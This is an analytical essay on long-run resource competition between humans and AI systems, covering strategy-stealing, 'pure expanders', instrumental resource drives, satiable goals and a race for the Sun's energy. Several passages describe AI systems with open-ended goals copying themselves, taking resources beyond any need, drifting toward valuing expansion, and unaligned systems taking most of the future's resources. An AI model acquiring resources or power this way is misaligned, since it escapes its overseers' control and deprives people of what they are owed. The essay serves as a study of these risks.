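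The symmetry argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* (2017), which considers games where the players' shares always add up to one. Taylor could find good general strategies only for coalitions that include a majority of the players. In one example, each player chooses an action, and only those who choose the most popular one get anything. Suppose there are 100 players and 1,000 actions, and 60 players secretly agree on one at random. The other 40 each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing it. They can copy the method and agree on an action of their own, but theirs won't be the most popular. As Christiano put it, a majority can steal a minority's strategies but not the other way round.

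The starting shares therefore matter to the argument. Another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, commented that he wasn't sure how the world would reach a point where humans held 99 per cent of the resources alongside unaligned AI. If people failed to solve alignment and deployed unaligned systems anyway, he expected those systems to get most of the resources. Strategy stealing would then do little to help people get them back.

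The argument also assumes the future is roughly zero-sum, meaning one actor's gain is another's loss. Christiano thought this reasonable because what is achievable in the long run depends largely on distant stars, which nobody can yet influence. Choices made now might bring colonisation forward only by a few decades, which makes little difference when stars change over millions of millennia. But if a race can use up a large part of the total resources, an actor could keep its 99 per cent share and still have very little.

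Finally, the argument depends on an actor's aims being independent of its capability. Christiano considered this the most important place where the argument could fail. If people could build very capable AI systems only with some particular aim, such as making paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips.

Christiano offered the assumption as a plausible default and listed eleven ways it could fail. His readers were more doubtful. Twenty-three of them estimated the probability that it was close enough to true to act on. Their answers ranged from 5 to 75 per cent, with a median of 28 per cent.

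### Strategies that are hard to copy

Carlsmith's 2025 talk lists several other ways the assumption could fail. An actor whose moral constraints rule out lying or stealing has fewer options than its rivals, like the law-abiding AI system in Hendrycks's example. A strategy might also cause the very thing an actor wants to prevent. If the fastest-growing economies relied on exploiting their workers, a society that cared about those workers could not copy the system without exploiting them too. Some people hope that free societies will turn out to be the most competitive. They have often seemed to be over the past century, but Carlsmith thinks that is too little evidence about all the political systems that might ever exist.

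Constraints can also be an advantage. An actor that never breaks its promises may find partners who would not risk dealing with a liar. In a long race with many possible partners, being trusted could easily be worth more than the occasional successful theft, but it helps little against a rival that needs nobody's cooperation.

Some actors have fragile things to protect. People need clean air and food, so a system that cared only about paperclips could threaten them with an engineered plague, but they could not threaten it with one. Christiano noted that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, so either side might have the advantage. As a last resort, people could go into storage and be revived after the conflict, though he expected most of them to be very unhappy about it.

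An AI system that aims at "whatever this person wants" has a further weakness, because a rival can change its aims by changing the person's mind. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion than others, so an actor with less persuasive values could copy its rival's campaign exactly and still lose supporters.

Copying a strategy usually requires understanding it. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai gave the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The person can see that the AI is getting better positions but can't do the same without handing every move over to an AI of their own. Wei Dai thought there was a fundamental tension between keeping an AI system responsive to its user's immediate preferences and having it plan as well as an unaligned rival. Christiano replied that the system he had in mind would have all the knowledge the unaligned systems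 had about which resources were worth having. His reply answers the objection only if owners accept decisions they can't fully understand.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk pointed out that a race to launch probes penalises careful actors, who lose time if they first think about what the probes should do. This delay would matter most in races for nearby stars, where a rival's head start is hardest to make up.

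Willingness to risk ruin is also hard to copy. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a conflict may leave all sides worse off and still look worthwhile to one of them beforehand. Suppose two actors are dividing 100 galaxies. One could accept 50, or demand 80 and threaten a war that would destroy all 100. If the demand has a 70 per cent chance of success and otherwise leads to war, it yields 56 galaxies on average. An actor that values every galaxy equally should therefore make the demand.

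Now suppose the other actor is nearly satisfied with 50 galaxies, valuing 50 at 90 points and 80 at 97. Making the same demand would give it an average of 68 points, compared with 90 from accepting the even split. It could still make the same threat, but the gamble would be bad by its own standards, and the threat would be less convincing to a rival that knew this. Even if both sides agree that war is wasteful, they can still insist on different peaceful divisions.

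Carlsmith concedes that his case against the assumption is slightly unfair, because he can choose the rival from every possible set of values. A bad actor might also have moral constraints or fragile people to protect, and then these would give neither side an advantage. No set of values is guaranteed to keep up with every possible competitor, so what matters in practice is which competitors are likely to appear. Pure expanders worry him most because their preferences suit the race so well.

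### When the means become the end

An actor with other aims that copies the strategy of pure expanders could slowly turn into one, as its parts start to value expansion for its own sake.

Suppose a company is founded to pay for a hospital, and for fifty years it promotes the managers whose divisions grow fastest. Some of them think about the hospital, while others just enjoy building a bigger company. The second group has nothing to distract it from growth, so it gradually fills the senior posts. When the time comes to sell the company and build the hospital, the people in charge may no longer want to, even if the founders' charter hasn't changed.

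The same could happen inside a large AI system whose parts compete for computing time or machinery. Carlsmith described this as a gradient towards pure expansion, because any part that starts to value growth for its own sake may gain a slight advantage. Checking copies against an original would not prevent this if the parts already differed or kept learning during the race. An instruction to stop racing is especially vulnerable because a probe uses it only at the end, so damage to it could go unnoticed for a billion years. Damage to the navigation program, by contrast, would soon put the probe out of the race.

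A designer could reduce the danger by running rehearsals in which the race appears to be over, or by making all the system's parts identical and preventing them from learning new aims. Either measure would take resources or reduce the system's ability to adapt. A short race would also reduce the danger because it would limit selection between colonies.

Not every change in values is a loss. Christiano was perhaps ten times less worried about ordinary drift between human generations than about other kinds of drift, partly because the same process produced the values people hold today. Carlsmith wants moral views to keep developing, and fears that a civilisation that shut down all competition would stagnate. Both would presumably see it as a failure if expansion became an end in itself merely because that helped win a race.

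### How much pure expanders would take

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, meaning that holding resources there would be much easier than seizing them. Hanson assumed the same for settled oases. On the commenter's view, leaving pure expanders unrestrained would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value on average.

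The same commenter acknowledged a serious counterargument. The most efficient structures for collecting energy or running computers might be enormous and unable to dodge incoming weapons. Owners would then have to use less efficient ones, and this loss of efficiency, which is easy to overlook, could mean that defence takes much more resources than it appears to.

The 20 per cent figure is a quick judgement rather than the result of a model. It treats the future as fully safe if defenders have the advantage and as lost if they don't. But a defensive advantage protects whoever arrives first, so if pure expanders reached half of the galaxies first, they could keep that half. The estimate is therefore reasonable only if pure expanders begin with a small share and are no faster than their rivals, which is roughly what Shulman argued.

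It also leaves out attempts to destroy resources rather than seize them. Some physicists have speculated that the vacuum of space could collapse into a more stable state, creating a bubble that would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter put the chance that an advanced actor could trigger this at around 40 per cent. If so, an actor with very few resources could destroy what all the others were competing for, and keeping up with pure expanders would not protect against this.

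### Whether a world of pure expanders would be worthless

The usual fear is that competition would eliminate consciousness, pleasure, beauty and leisure, because they use resources that could go into growth. Carlsmith compares this to an employer who gives workers only enough holiday to keep them productive, and none once it can build workers that don't need it.

Carlsmith also thinks people underestimate how capable pure expanders would have to be. Real locusts are not very competitive in the long run, and a cancer that kills its host dies with it. Actors that spread between galaxies would need excellent spacecraft, a deep understanding of the universe, and probably minds far more capable than any human's. He told ForeCast that such a world would contain "godlike minds", though they might not be conscious. At the talk, a listener suggested that an intelligent system might release a mindless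 self-copying plague in each galaxy. Carlsmith thought that might work for a while, but that the plague would probably lose to rivals that could solve new problems.

Whether these minds would have experiences is an open question. Competition could not easily eliminate consciousness if it comes with any sufficiently sophisticated mind that models itself and the world, but probably would if consciousness depends on some feature that a designer could leave out without loss. Pleasure seems less secure than consciousness. Carlsmith doubts that cooperation between strong actors would amount to love, since it gives them no reason to be kind to the weak, but he thinks a changing variety of competitors might be better than a universe filled with identical paperclips.

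Intelligence alone would not make pure expanders good, even if there were moral truths for them to discover. Carlsmith imagines a branch of mathematics in which being wrong made an actor more powerful. Selection for power would then favour minds that were brilliant at everything except that branch. Similarly, it could favour minds that understood morality but were only weakly moved by it.

A world with experiences could also be worse than an empty one. A reader of Shulman's post worried that probes might suffer, and that running out of energy might feel like starving. The reply was that a probe is mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, so any suffering during the race would be small compared with the lives the Eudaimonians could create afterwards. Pure expanders would create no such lives to outweigh the suffering, and their wars could add much more of it.

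Carlsmith compares his uncertainty to people's mixed feelings about wild nature, which contains both beauty and an enormous amount of pain. He thinks the chance that unconstrained competition would be extremely bad is high enough that nobody should simply let it happen. In the interview, he also regretted popularising the word "locust", because it suggests a pest. Actors may value growth for its own sake to very different degrees, and he would like any bargain about the future to include as many of them as possible.

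## Whether limited appetites stop the expansion

Shulman's Locusts and Eudaimonians both wanted as much of the universe as they could get, but many AI systems might want far less. A system that runs one city's power grid, for example, has no obvious use for resources in other galaxies. If every system were like this, whether they would still race for resources would depend on what limits their goals and how else extra resources could help achieve them.

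A narrow goal can still be unlimited. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) expected advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", including one to acquire resources, "unless explicitly counteracted". His usual example is a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, he argued that such a robot would copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, because space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal. The robot could use computing power for its algorithms and, as *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds, money for chess books and tutors. Its goal concerns only chess, but if that goal is to win as many games as possible, no number of wins is enough, so it is as open-ended as computing the digits of pi.

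Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, agrees with the underlying idea but thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to file tax returns, but they file them because not filing would interfere with other things they want. An AI system might collect asteroids for the same kind of reason.

### Four kinds of limited goal

Writers use "bounded" for goals with quite different effects on expansion.

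A *fixed target* is something an actor either achieves or fails to achieve. Bostrom's example is a system that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, more steel is useless, but more resources could still help it check that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each repeated check is worth much less than the last, but if checking has no downside and the system has nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop.

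An actor with *steeply diminishing returns* always benefits from more resources, but by less and less. Some goals of this kind have a ceiling and others do not. Suppose an actor with x units gets 1 − e^(−x) of what it wants. It is 99 per cent satisfied at 4.6 units, and anything more can add at most the last 1 per cent. If its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of x instead, going from one billion units to two billion adds as much as going from one unit to two. That actor would keep taking free resources for ever, though it would risk little of what it already had to get them.

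*Local concern* means caring only about one place or one period. Caring only about one place restrains an actor less than it seems to. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still use the rest of the cosmos to build computers to calculate the best use of the planet, and defences to protect it. Caring only about one period is a stronger restraint, because a system that cares only about what happens before Friday gains nothing from a probe that reports back next century.

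Merely caring less about the future is a weaker limit. Suppose an actor discounts the future exponentially, while the speed of light prevents its territory from growing exponentially. Bostrom concludes that if launching probes is worth the resources at all, it stays worth them, because the actor discounts the resources needed for a launch 100 million years from now along with the benefit.

A *dislike of large side effects* is the only one of the four that makes expansion itself undesirable. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the extreme case of a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. One objection to Bostrom is that, on his own view, high intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, and many goals conflict with filling the universe with machinery. A superintelligence might value unspoiled nature, for example. The exact wording of such a goal matters, because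 a system that aims to avoid disturbing other planets can stay at home, while one that aims to keep them undisturbed has a reason to go and guard them.

### One exception is enough

Limited appetites stop an unrestrained race only if every actor able to expand has a limited appetite. In the example of the hundred asteroid miners, ninety-nine had limited appetites, and the hundredth still took almost the whole belt.

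Ensuring that every AI system has limited goals is hard when there are many systems. Suppose each of 1,000 systems has an independent 1 per cent chance of having an open-ended goal. The chance that at least one of them does is then 99.996 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, developers would have to get each system's chance below about one in 100,000.

The calculation changes if the systems are not independent. If all 1,000 were copies of one design, there might be a 99 per cent chance that none had an open-ended goal and a 1 per cent chance that all did. Uniformity would make a single exception less likely, but one mistake would affect every system. Uniformity would also be hard to maintain when many developers build systems for different purposes.

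### Extra resources as insurance

Bostrom's paperclip checker collects resources to reduce its chance of failure. How far it goes depends on what each unit costs it.

Let success be worth 1 to the system. Suppose it is certain to fail with no extra units, and that each unit reduces its chance of failure to 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of what it was before. After x units the chance of failure is e^(−x). If each unit costs c, the system's position is worth

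1 − e^(−x) − cx

Another unit is worth taking as long as e^(−x) is more than c, so the system stops at

x = ln(1/c)

If the cost c is zero, the expansion never stops. If c is one millionth of the value of success, the expansion stops at 13.8 units, a very modest amount given how small c is.

The result depends heavily on how quickly extra units reduce the risk. The exponential formula suits independent backups, where the failure of one doesn't make the others more likely to fail. If the backups might share an unnoticed flaw, each one reduces the risk less. The last column of the table assumes that the chance of failure falls only as 1/(1 + x).

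| Cost per unit (success = 1) | Units taken, independent backups | Units taken, slower fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 6.9 | 31 |
| One millionth | 13.8 | 999 |
| One trillionth | 27.6 | 999,999 |
| Nothing | No limit | No limit |

A small disincentive to acquiring each unit of resources reliably limits expansion only when the risks are ones that extra resources quickly reduce. A system guarding against unknown dangers could have a fixed target and still seek a great deal of resources.

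Machines that copy themselves are a further problem, because most of the effort comes at the start. Bostrom notes that a single successful self-copying probe could eventually colonise much of the observable universe, if nobody else lives there. The system that stopped at 13.8 units still has a one-in-a-million chance of failure. If launching such a probe means sacrificing less than a millionth of the value of success, and the probe's descendants would remove nearly all the remaining risk, the system should launch it. After that, the system gives up nothing more for each further star. A designer could prevent this by making the system count every star its machines take as a loss, which amounts to penalising large side effects.

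Bostrom drew his conclusion about unlimited acquisition for a superintelligent singleton. He warned that it might not apply to agents competing with others of similar power, because he thought nobody yet understood their strategic situation. A late starter might find everything already claimed. Each additional unit taken might also alarm the neighbours more. The insurance argument is therefore weaker in a multipolar world than it looks for a system alone in an empty universe.

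### Guarding against a growing rival

Rivals also give a satisfied actor a reason to expand. Suppose a rival has R units of resources, and the satisfied actor needs a fraction d of that amount for defence, on top of what its goal requires. If R grows at 30 per cent a year and d stays constant, the amount needed for defence, dR, also grows at 30 per cent a year. It stops growing only if d falls fast enough to offset the growth in R.

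Suppose an actor has 100 units of resources, needs ten for its goal and can use the other 90 for defence. Its rival also starts with 100 units and grows continuously at 30 per cent a year. Let d be the units of defence the actor needs for each unit the rival owns. If d is one tenth, the 90 units are enough until the rival has 900, which takes about seven years. If d is one thousandth, they are enough for about 23 years. Reducing d a hundredfold therefore delays the point at which the defence fails by about 15 years, but doesn't prevent it. The actor can stop expanding for good only if the force a rival can bring against it has a limit, however much the rival owns.

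Satisfied actors could even drive one another to expand. Suppose two of them each need ten units for their own goals plus d times what the other holds. Each then needs

10 / (1 − d)

If d is 0.5, that is 20 units each, and if d is 0.9, it is 100. If d is 1 or more, no amount is enough for both, so they keep building as fast as they can, even though neither wants anything beyond its ten units.

Larger groups reach this point at a lower d. If each of n actors guards against all the others combined, each needs 10/(1 − d(n − 1)) units. With five actors and a d of one tenth, that is about 17. With eleven actors and the same d, no amount satisfies everyone. This is close to a worst case, because an actor would have to be very suspicious to prepare for an attack by all ten others at once. Still, expansion is possible even when no participant is greedy, and trust can matter as much as appetite.

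### Goals with one open-ended part

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training would probably leave a powerful AI with a complicated mixture of preferences. Some might be easy to satisfy, but if even one were open-ended, the system would always have a use for more resources.

A system whose main goal needs only limited resources can still want unlimited resources for a minor one, at least if the values of its goals simply add up. Suppose a system cares about keeping a city's lights on and, very slightly, about computing digits of pi. It values s units of resources spent on the lights at 1,000,000 × (1 − e^(−s)), and each unit spent on pi at 1. The next unit adds more value when spent on the lights as long as 1,000,000 × e^(−s) is above 1, so the system spends its first 13.8 units or so on the lights and everything after that on pi.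 Once the lights are covered, a second galaxy is worth as much to the system as the first, even though it cares about the lights a million times more than about pi.

This system would also be hard to recognise, because if it had ten units, it would spend all ten on the lights, just as a system with no interest in pi would.

Still, a weak open-ended preference leads to endless expansion only where a system can take resources while giving up almost nothing, as the owner of self-copying probes might. Our system values a unit of resources used on pi at 1, so it would leave that unit alone if taking it meant giving up something it valued at 2.

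The system would take unclaimed asteroids as eagerly as any open-ended actor, but it would be far less willing to fight for somebody else's than an actor that cared only about pi. Suppose each holds 1,000 units and could start a war with a 99 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. The actor that cares only about pi would fight for a prize of just over ten units. The system with the city to look after has more than a million points of value to lose, so it would need a prize of about 10,000 units.

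A system's goals also need not add up in this way. If a system judged its success by whichever of its goals was doing worst, extra digits of pi would be worthless once calculating them was no longer that goal. This reply shows that such a system is possible, but it provides little evidence of how likely one is, because nobody knows how to make sure that training produces this structure.

The other common reply is that mixed goals could also protect people. Christiano has argued, in online exchanges with Soares, that a system that cared about people even very slightly might spare them, because doing so would take a tiny fraction of the resources it could reach. This depends on which small preferences the system happens to have, and the system would still expand and take nearly everything else.

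### How limited appetites make agreement easier

Satiable goals cannot end a race on their own, but they change it in useful ways, most simply by reducing the number of actors who take part. This reduces waste less than one might expect. By the contest formula with an r of 1, a hundred racers together use up resources worth 99 per cent of the prize, and two racers still use up half its value. The waste disappears only when one racer is left, and that racer then takes everything.

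The effect on bargaining is much larger. Suppose an open-ended actor and a satiable one have a million units to divide, and the satiable one gets a fraction 1 − e^(−x) of what it wants from x units. Ten units would give it 99.995 per cent of what it wants. The open-ended actor can offer this by giving up one hundred-thousandth of the total, which leaves both close to their best possible outcomes. Two open-ended actors cannot make such a deal, because every unit one gains is a unit the other loses.

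Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, suggested deliberately building an AI with a *resource-satiable* goal, meaning one that a limited amount of resources can satisfy. Other AIs could satisfy this goal using very few resources. For instance, the AI might want each of them to make a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file, and it would then have a reason to do them favours in return. Bostrom had in mind AIs in distant parts of the universe, with which no communication is possible, so each side would have to predict what the other would do. The same logic should apply more simply to neighbouring AIs.

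He combined the two kinds of goal in a formula. Leaving out a very small term, it is

U = U₁(1 + γU₂)

where U₁ is the main goal, which may be open-ended, U₂ is the share of other AIs that make a cookie, and γ is the weight given to cookies. Suppose U₁ is the number of galaxies turned into paperclips, the AI controls 100 billion galaxies, and γ is 0.1. Raising U₂ from zero to 1 per cent multiplies U by 1.001, so the AI would give up as many as 100 million galaxies for it. (Bostrom's text has a billion, which is ten times what his formula gives.) If only a millionth of that went to purposes that people care about, it would still be a hundred galaxies.

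Bostrom warned that if the AI rewarded others according to how many of them made cookies, they might copy themselves just to collect more of the reward, and could waste as much on this as the reward was worth. An actor that is easy to satisfy can therefore still start a small race among others for the reward it offers.

Human goals are partly satiable. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5 per cent of it could pay everyone alive in 2018 $40,000 a year. They argue that once a state is rich enough, it may hardly matter whether it gives away 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent of its income, as long as it gives something. They expect most people to feel similarly about power, and to prefer guaranteed control over their own lives to a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten people's lives.

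Some humane goals have no such limit. For someone who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible, one more happy mind adds the same amount whether ten or ten billion already exist. Ordinary people's wants might also grow if technology offered new, resource-intensive ways of living well, especially to minds that run on computers.

### Whether prosperity reduces conflict

The researcher Ben Garfinkel applied the idea to war in "Growth and Civil War" (2023), which Assadi quotes. Prosperity gives people more to gain from robbing a rich neighbour, but it also makes them more content with what they have. Garfinkel uses evidence about people's preferences to argue that contentment grows fast enough to outweigh the larger potential gain.

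How a country values extra wealth can determine whether it would go to war. In a simple example, two countries have equal wealth, and the winner of a war would take everything except what the loser needs for subsistence. The war destroys nothing. Each country values wealth by its logarithm, so each extra unit matters less than the last. If both start at twice subsistence, defeat is about 1.7 times as bad as victory is good, and a country would fight if its chance of winning was better than 63 per cent. If both start at a thousand times subsistence, defeat is ten times as bad as victory is good, and a country would need a 91 per cent chance. A country that valued every unit equally would need only about a 50 per cent chance in either case.

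Some evidence supports the idea that satisfied people fight less, though it concerns people within single countries. Blattman and Miguel report in *Civil War* that low incomes and slow growth are robustly linked to civil war. This doesn't show that satisfaction is what makes people in richer countries fight less, since wealth also pays for police and gives people jobs to lose. Esteban and Ray (2016), in *Conflict and Development*, treat the common belief that conflict declines with growth as one that needs critical examination.

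Assadi also warns that people's quickly diminishing interest in extra wealth is a fact about present human psychology and could change. AI systems need not share it at all. If they don't, greater wealth gives no reason to expect them to agree more easily.

### How many satisfied actors it would take

Satisfied actors have resources to spare, and they could use them together to restrain the rest. How large a share of all resources they would need depends on how hard restraint is. Let e be the number of units needed to police one unit in the hands of an open-ended actor, and let h be the fraction of their own holdings that satisfied actors can spare and are willing to use. If satisfied actors hold a share s of everything, they can restrain the others as long as sh is at least e(1 − s), which gives

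s ≥ e / (e + h)

The table assumes that satisfied actors can spare 90 per cent of what they hold.

| Units needed to police one unit | All are willing | Half are willing | One in ten is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 1 | 53% | 69% | 92% |
| 3 | 77% | 87% | 97% |

Nobody can yet measure e for a conflict among advanced AI systems, so the table shows which factors matter but does not forecast the outcome. If restraining an actor takes few resources compared with what it has, a willing minority is enough. If it takes as many resources as that actor has, satisfied actors need a majority of all resources, even when all of them help.

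These are shares of resources, so it may not be enough for most of the actors to have limited appetites. The ninety-nine satisfied miners hold 990 asteroids. If they can spare half, and policing a miner takes a tenth of the resources that miner holds, they can restrain one with up to 4,950 asteroids, or about half of one per cent of the belt. If the hundredth miner starts with ten asteroids and grows at 30 per cent a year, they have about 21 years to act before it becomes too strong for them.

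Willingness may be the harder part, because the qualities that keep an actor from racing also tend to keep it from policing others. An actor that cares only about its own planet has little reason to protect distant stars. A system that wants to avoid large side effects might see policing as interference it should avoid. And any satisfied actor would rather leave the work to the others. An open-ended actor could also get them to agree not to interfere by offering them the little they want. The miners might accept a guarantee of their ten asteroids each and let the hundredth have the rest, which would divide the belt the same way as the unrestrained race.

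### Whether developers can build satisfied systems

There is little evidence on this, and most of it comes from small tests of language models. In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested models for something close to satiability, using simple simulated tasks with many steps. In some tasks, the models had to keep a quantity near a target, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. The models often did well at first, and in some runs they did well to the end. In other runs they began to push the quantity ever higher, and once this started they usually did not recover.

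The result suggests that a model can understand a limited goal and still fail to keep to it. It is weak evidence about any desire for resources, because the models may have just been repeating an earlier action, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones.

Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues (2025) shifted a language model's answers to questions about gambles towards more or less risk by altering its internal activity while it ran. An AI system that preferred a small certain reward to a gamble on a large one would be easier to bargain with, for the same reason as the wealthy countries in the example of war. But choosing the safer of two bets on paper is weak evidence that a system would turn down control of real computers or money.

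A more direct test would give an AI agent a job that needs a known amount of computing power, let it take much more, and vary the price. Based on the insurance calculation, a system with a limited goal should take less as the price rises, and very little at even a modest price. A system with a hidden open-ended preference might behave the same way while resources are scarce and differ only once its other goals are nearly satisfied. Experimenters would therefore have to offer far more computing power than the job could use and keep the test running long after the job was done.

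## The race for the Solar System and what it leaves for people on Earth

The Sun is the largest unclaimed source of energy within reach. It gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³, so a thousandth of the Sun's output would be roughly 20 billion times current human use. An actor that collected that much could outproduce everyone on Earth without sending anything to another star.

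Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, divides competition for the long-term future into three stages. Actors compete first for the Earth, using AI or machines that copy themselves, then for the Sun's energy, and finally for the rest of the galaxy. Each stage begins only if nobody has won the one before. Stone guesses that the contest for the Earth will determine about 70 per cent of how the long-term future turns out and the contest for the Sun about 30 per cent, leaving almost nothing to be decided by the contest for the galaxy.

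The galaxy gets so little weight because a race to the stars would probably start with a race to collect the Sun's energy. Suppose one actor sends a craft straight to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, while another uses the same resources to collect sunlight. A rocket would be unlikely to make the trip in much less than a century. Lasers could push a craft faster, but once the second actor dominated the Solar System, it could block the beams and leave the craft unable to slow down. The second actor would also have enough energy to launch thousands of its own craft.

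### How a swarm of collectors grows

A *Dyson swarm*, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. In Stone's version, robots mine asteroids, turn the material into collectors and use the collectors' power to mine more. The timing comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury, in which mining takes 31 years and 99 per cent of the material comes out in the last four years.

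For that to happen, the total has to grow a hundredfold in four years, or slightly more than threefold a year. At that pace, the swarm reaches a thousandth of its final size only six years before the end, so most of the race is over while the swarm is still small.

Some of Stone's figures need correcting. He says a thousandth of a swarm would produce 700 million times the Earth's energy. It would produce 20 billion times the energy humans use, or about 2 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He also calls the plan's five-year construction time "essentially the doubling time", but if the swarm doubled only every five years, the last four years would supply 43 per cent of the material, not 99 per cent.

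Growth this fast makes a head start very valuable. In one of Stone's examples, the first mover has about five times as much energy as its rival after 36 years, a gap that a lead of about a year and a half would produce. In another, a first mover's collectors cover 80 times their original area after four years. If the first mover began with $500 million, a rival starting then would need $40 billion to match it. If the rival also invested $500 million and grew at the same rate, the ratio would stay at 80 to one until all the available sunlight was claimed.

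The advantage depends on how long the head start is compared with the doubling time. The table assumes that two actors invest the same amount, grow equally fast and leave each other alone until they have taken all the Sun's light between them.

| Doubling time | Leader's share, one year ahead | Leader's share, four years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 7½ months (threefold a year) | 75% | 99% |
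| 1 year | 67% | 94% |
| 5 years | 53% | 64% |

Nobody knows which row is realistic. Stone expects a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years, but calls this a subjective opinion. A commenter on his work calculated that a colony starting at a million tonnes and doubling every month could take Mercury apart in about four years.

Better technology could also cancel a head start. If a follower's collectors quadrupled each year while the leader's tripled, the follower would close a gap of 80 to one in about 15 years.

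### Moving closer to the Sun

Solar collectors can shade one another. An actor could build inside a rival's orbit and intercept its sunlight, and the rival could respond by building even closer to the Sun. Building closer also saves material. At a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight is a hundred times as strong, so enclosing the Sun takes only a hundredth of the area.

Heat limits how close to the Sun solar collectors can work. A flat black sheet that cools from both sides would reach about 770°C at a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and at a thirtieth it would be about as hot as melting iron. Ordinary solar cells would fail much farther out.

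Stone thinks this race favours whoever has the best design, which makes a lasting division of the Sun among several owners less likely. In the contest model, this would correspond to a high *r*, since slightly better heat resistance could win nearly all the light. But shading matters only late in the race. A swarm that blocks 1 per cent of the Sun's light takes, on average, 1 per cent of the light reaching the collectors behind it. By the time it blocks half, the owners of those collectors have had years to notice and may have enough energy to attack it.

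### Whether growth on Earth decides the race first

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggested to Stone that growth on Earth might give one actor a decisive lead before anyone went to space. The reasoning is in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more workers, so a larger economy may also grow faster. In the simplest model, output after *t* years is

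Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the pace. If one country starts with twice the output of another, the smaller country's output has only doubled by the time the formula sends the larger one's to infinity. Real growth would hit a limit first, but the gap could be enormous by then.

Countries that trade with each other grow more like a single bloc, so one country would need over half of world output to outgrow all the others. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and thinks a similar rise could raise the US share to about 70 per cent.

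His main reason for doubt is that other countries could acquire the leader's technology. For example, American AI companies would compete to sell their systems to factories in Germany, and the new robots would then be in Germany. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest only through a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a big enough head start, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

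Space could make a country's economic lead permanent. A country that had 90 per cent of world output only because of better technology might lose that position when others caught up. But if it had taken 90 per cent of the Sun's light by then, matching its technology would not be enough to end its lead. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could seize more than 90 per cent of the Solar System.

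Stone's second stage matters more than the objection implies, because energy use on Earth is limited. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is only about 9,000 times present human energy use, and waste heat would cause trouble well before use reached that level. Using a hundred times as much energy as today would heat the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If energy use grew continuously at 30 per cent a year, it would reach that point in 15 years. Output could keep growing through more efficient use of energy, but an actor that wanted much more energy would have to go beyond the Earth.

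Other commenters doubted that anyone would get a long head start. One argued that machines able to build a swarm could also build factories on Earth, so every power that had them would already be expanding as fast as it could. Another compared the step from today's space research to a self-copying factory among the asteroids with the step from a medieval blacksmith to a modern battery plant. Only a vast programme could take that step quickly, the commenter argued, and everyone would see it. Stone puts the chance that someone could disguise a swarm as an asteroid mine at only about 20 per cent, and doubts the disguise would last long. But he thinks a weaker power might still risk far more of its economy on space than its rivals would.

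Rockets are a more obvious source of a head start. A podcast episode summarised in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026 discusses why Elon Musk's SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The United States might use this lead to keep rivals out of space, and those rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Avi Parrack, one of the speakers, expects the United States to build the ability to keep rivals out but refrain from using it.

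### A race too short for selection

If a lead of a year or two is enough to win most of the Sun, the multipolar world may end before selection has had much time to favour single-minded expanders. Hanson's colonists became single-minded over a very long series of generations. Stone's race lasts about 36 years, so an early start can easily matter more than single-mindedness. An actor that diverts a twentieth of its growth to other purposes takes about 5 per cent longer to reach any given size, which is a delay of roughly a year and a half over 31 years. A pure expander that started two years later would still lose to it. The actor could also postpone its other purposes for three decades, which is much easier than postponing them for a billion years.

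The winner could therefore have almost any goals, so how the Sun is used would depend on who happened to be first. The race may favour actors that skip safety checks. If a swarm is run by many AI systems that learn and copy themselves, those systems could also start competing with each other, even if the swarm had a single owner at the start.

A single owner could decide who launches craft towards other stars, which would prevent the long race in Hanson's model. If several owners shared the Sun, peace might be fragile, because defenders would have a much smaller advantage than in wars between stars. Stone puts that advantage at perhaps five to one, partly because an attacker 100 light-years away can't see what defences it will meet or quickly find out whether it hit anything. Light crosses the planets' orbits in hours, so an attacker inside the Solar System could learn both much sooner.

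### What happens to slowly growing claims

Most people's claims on resources, such as a house, a field or a state pension, grow slowly. Whether the race would displace them depends on whether other actors respect those claims and whether people can invest in the growth the race produces.

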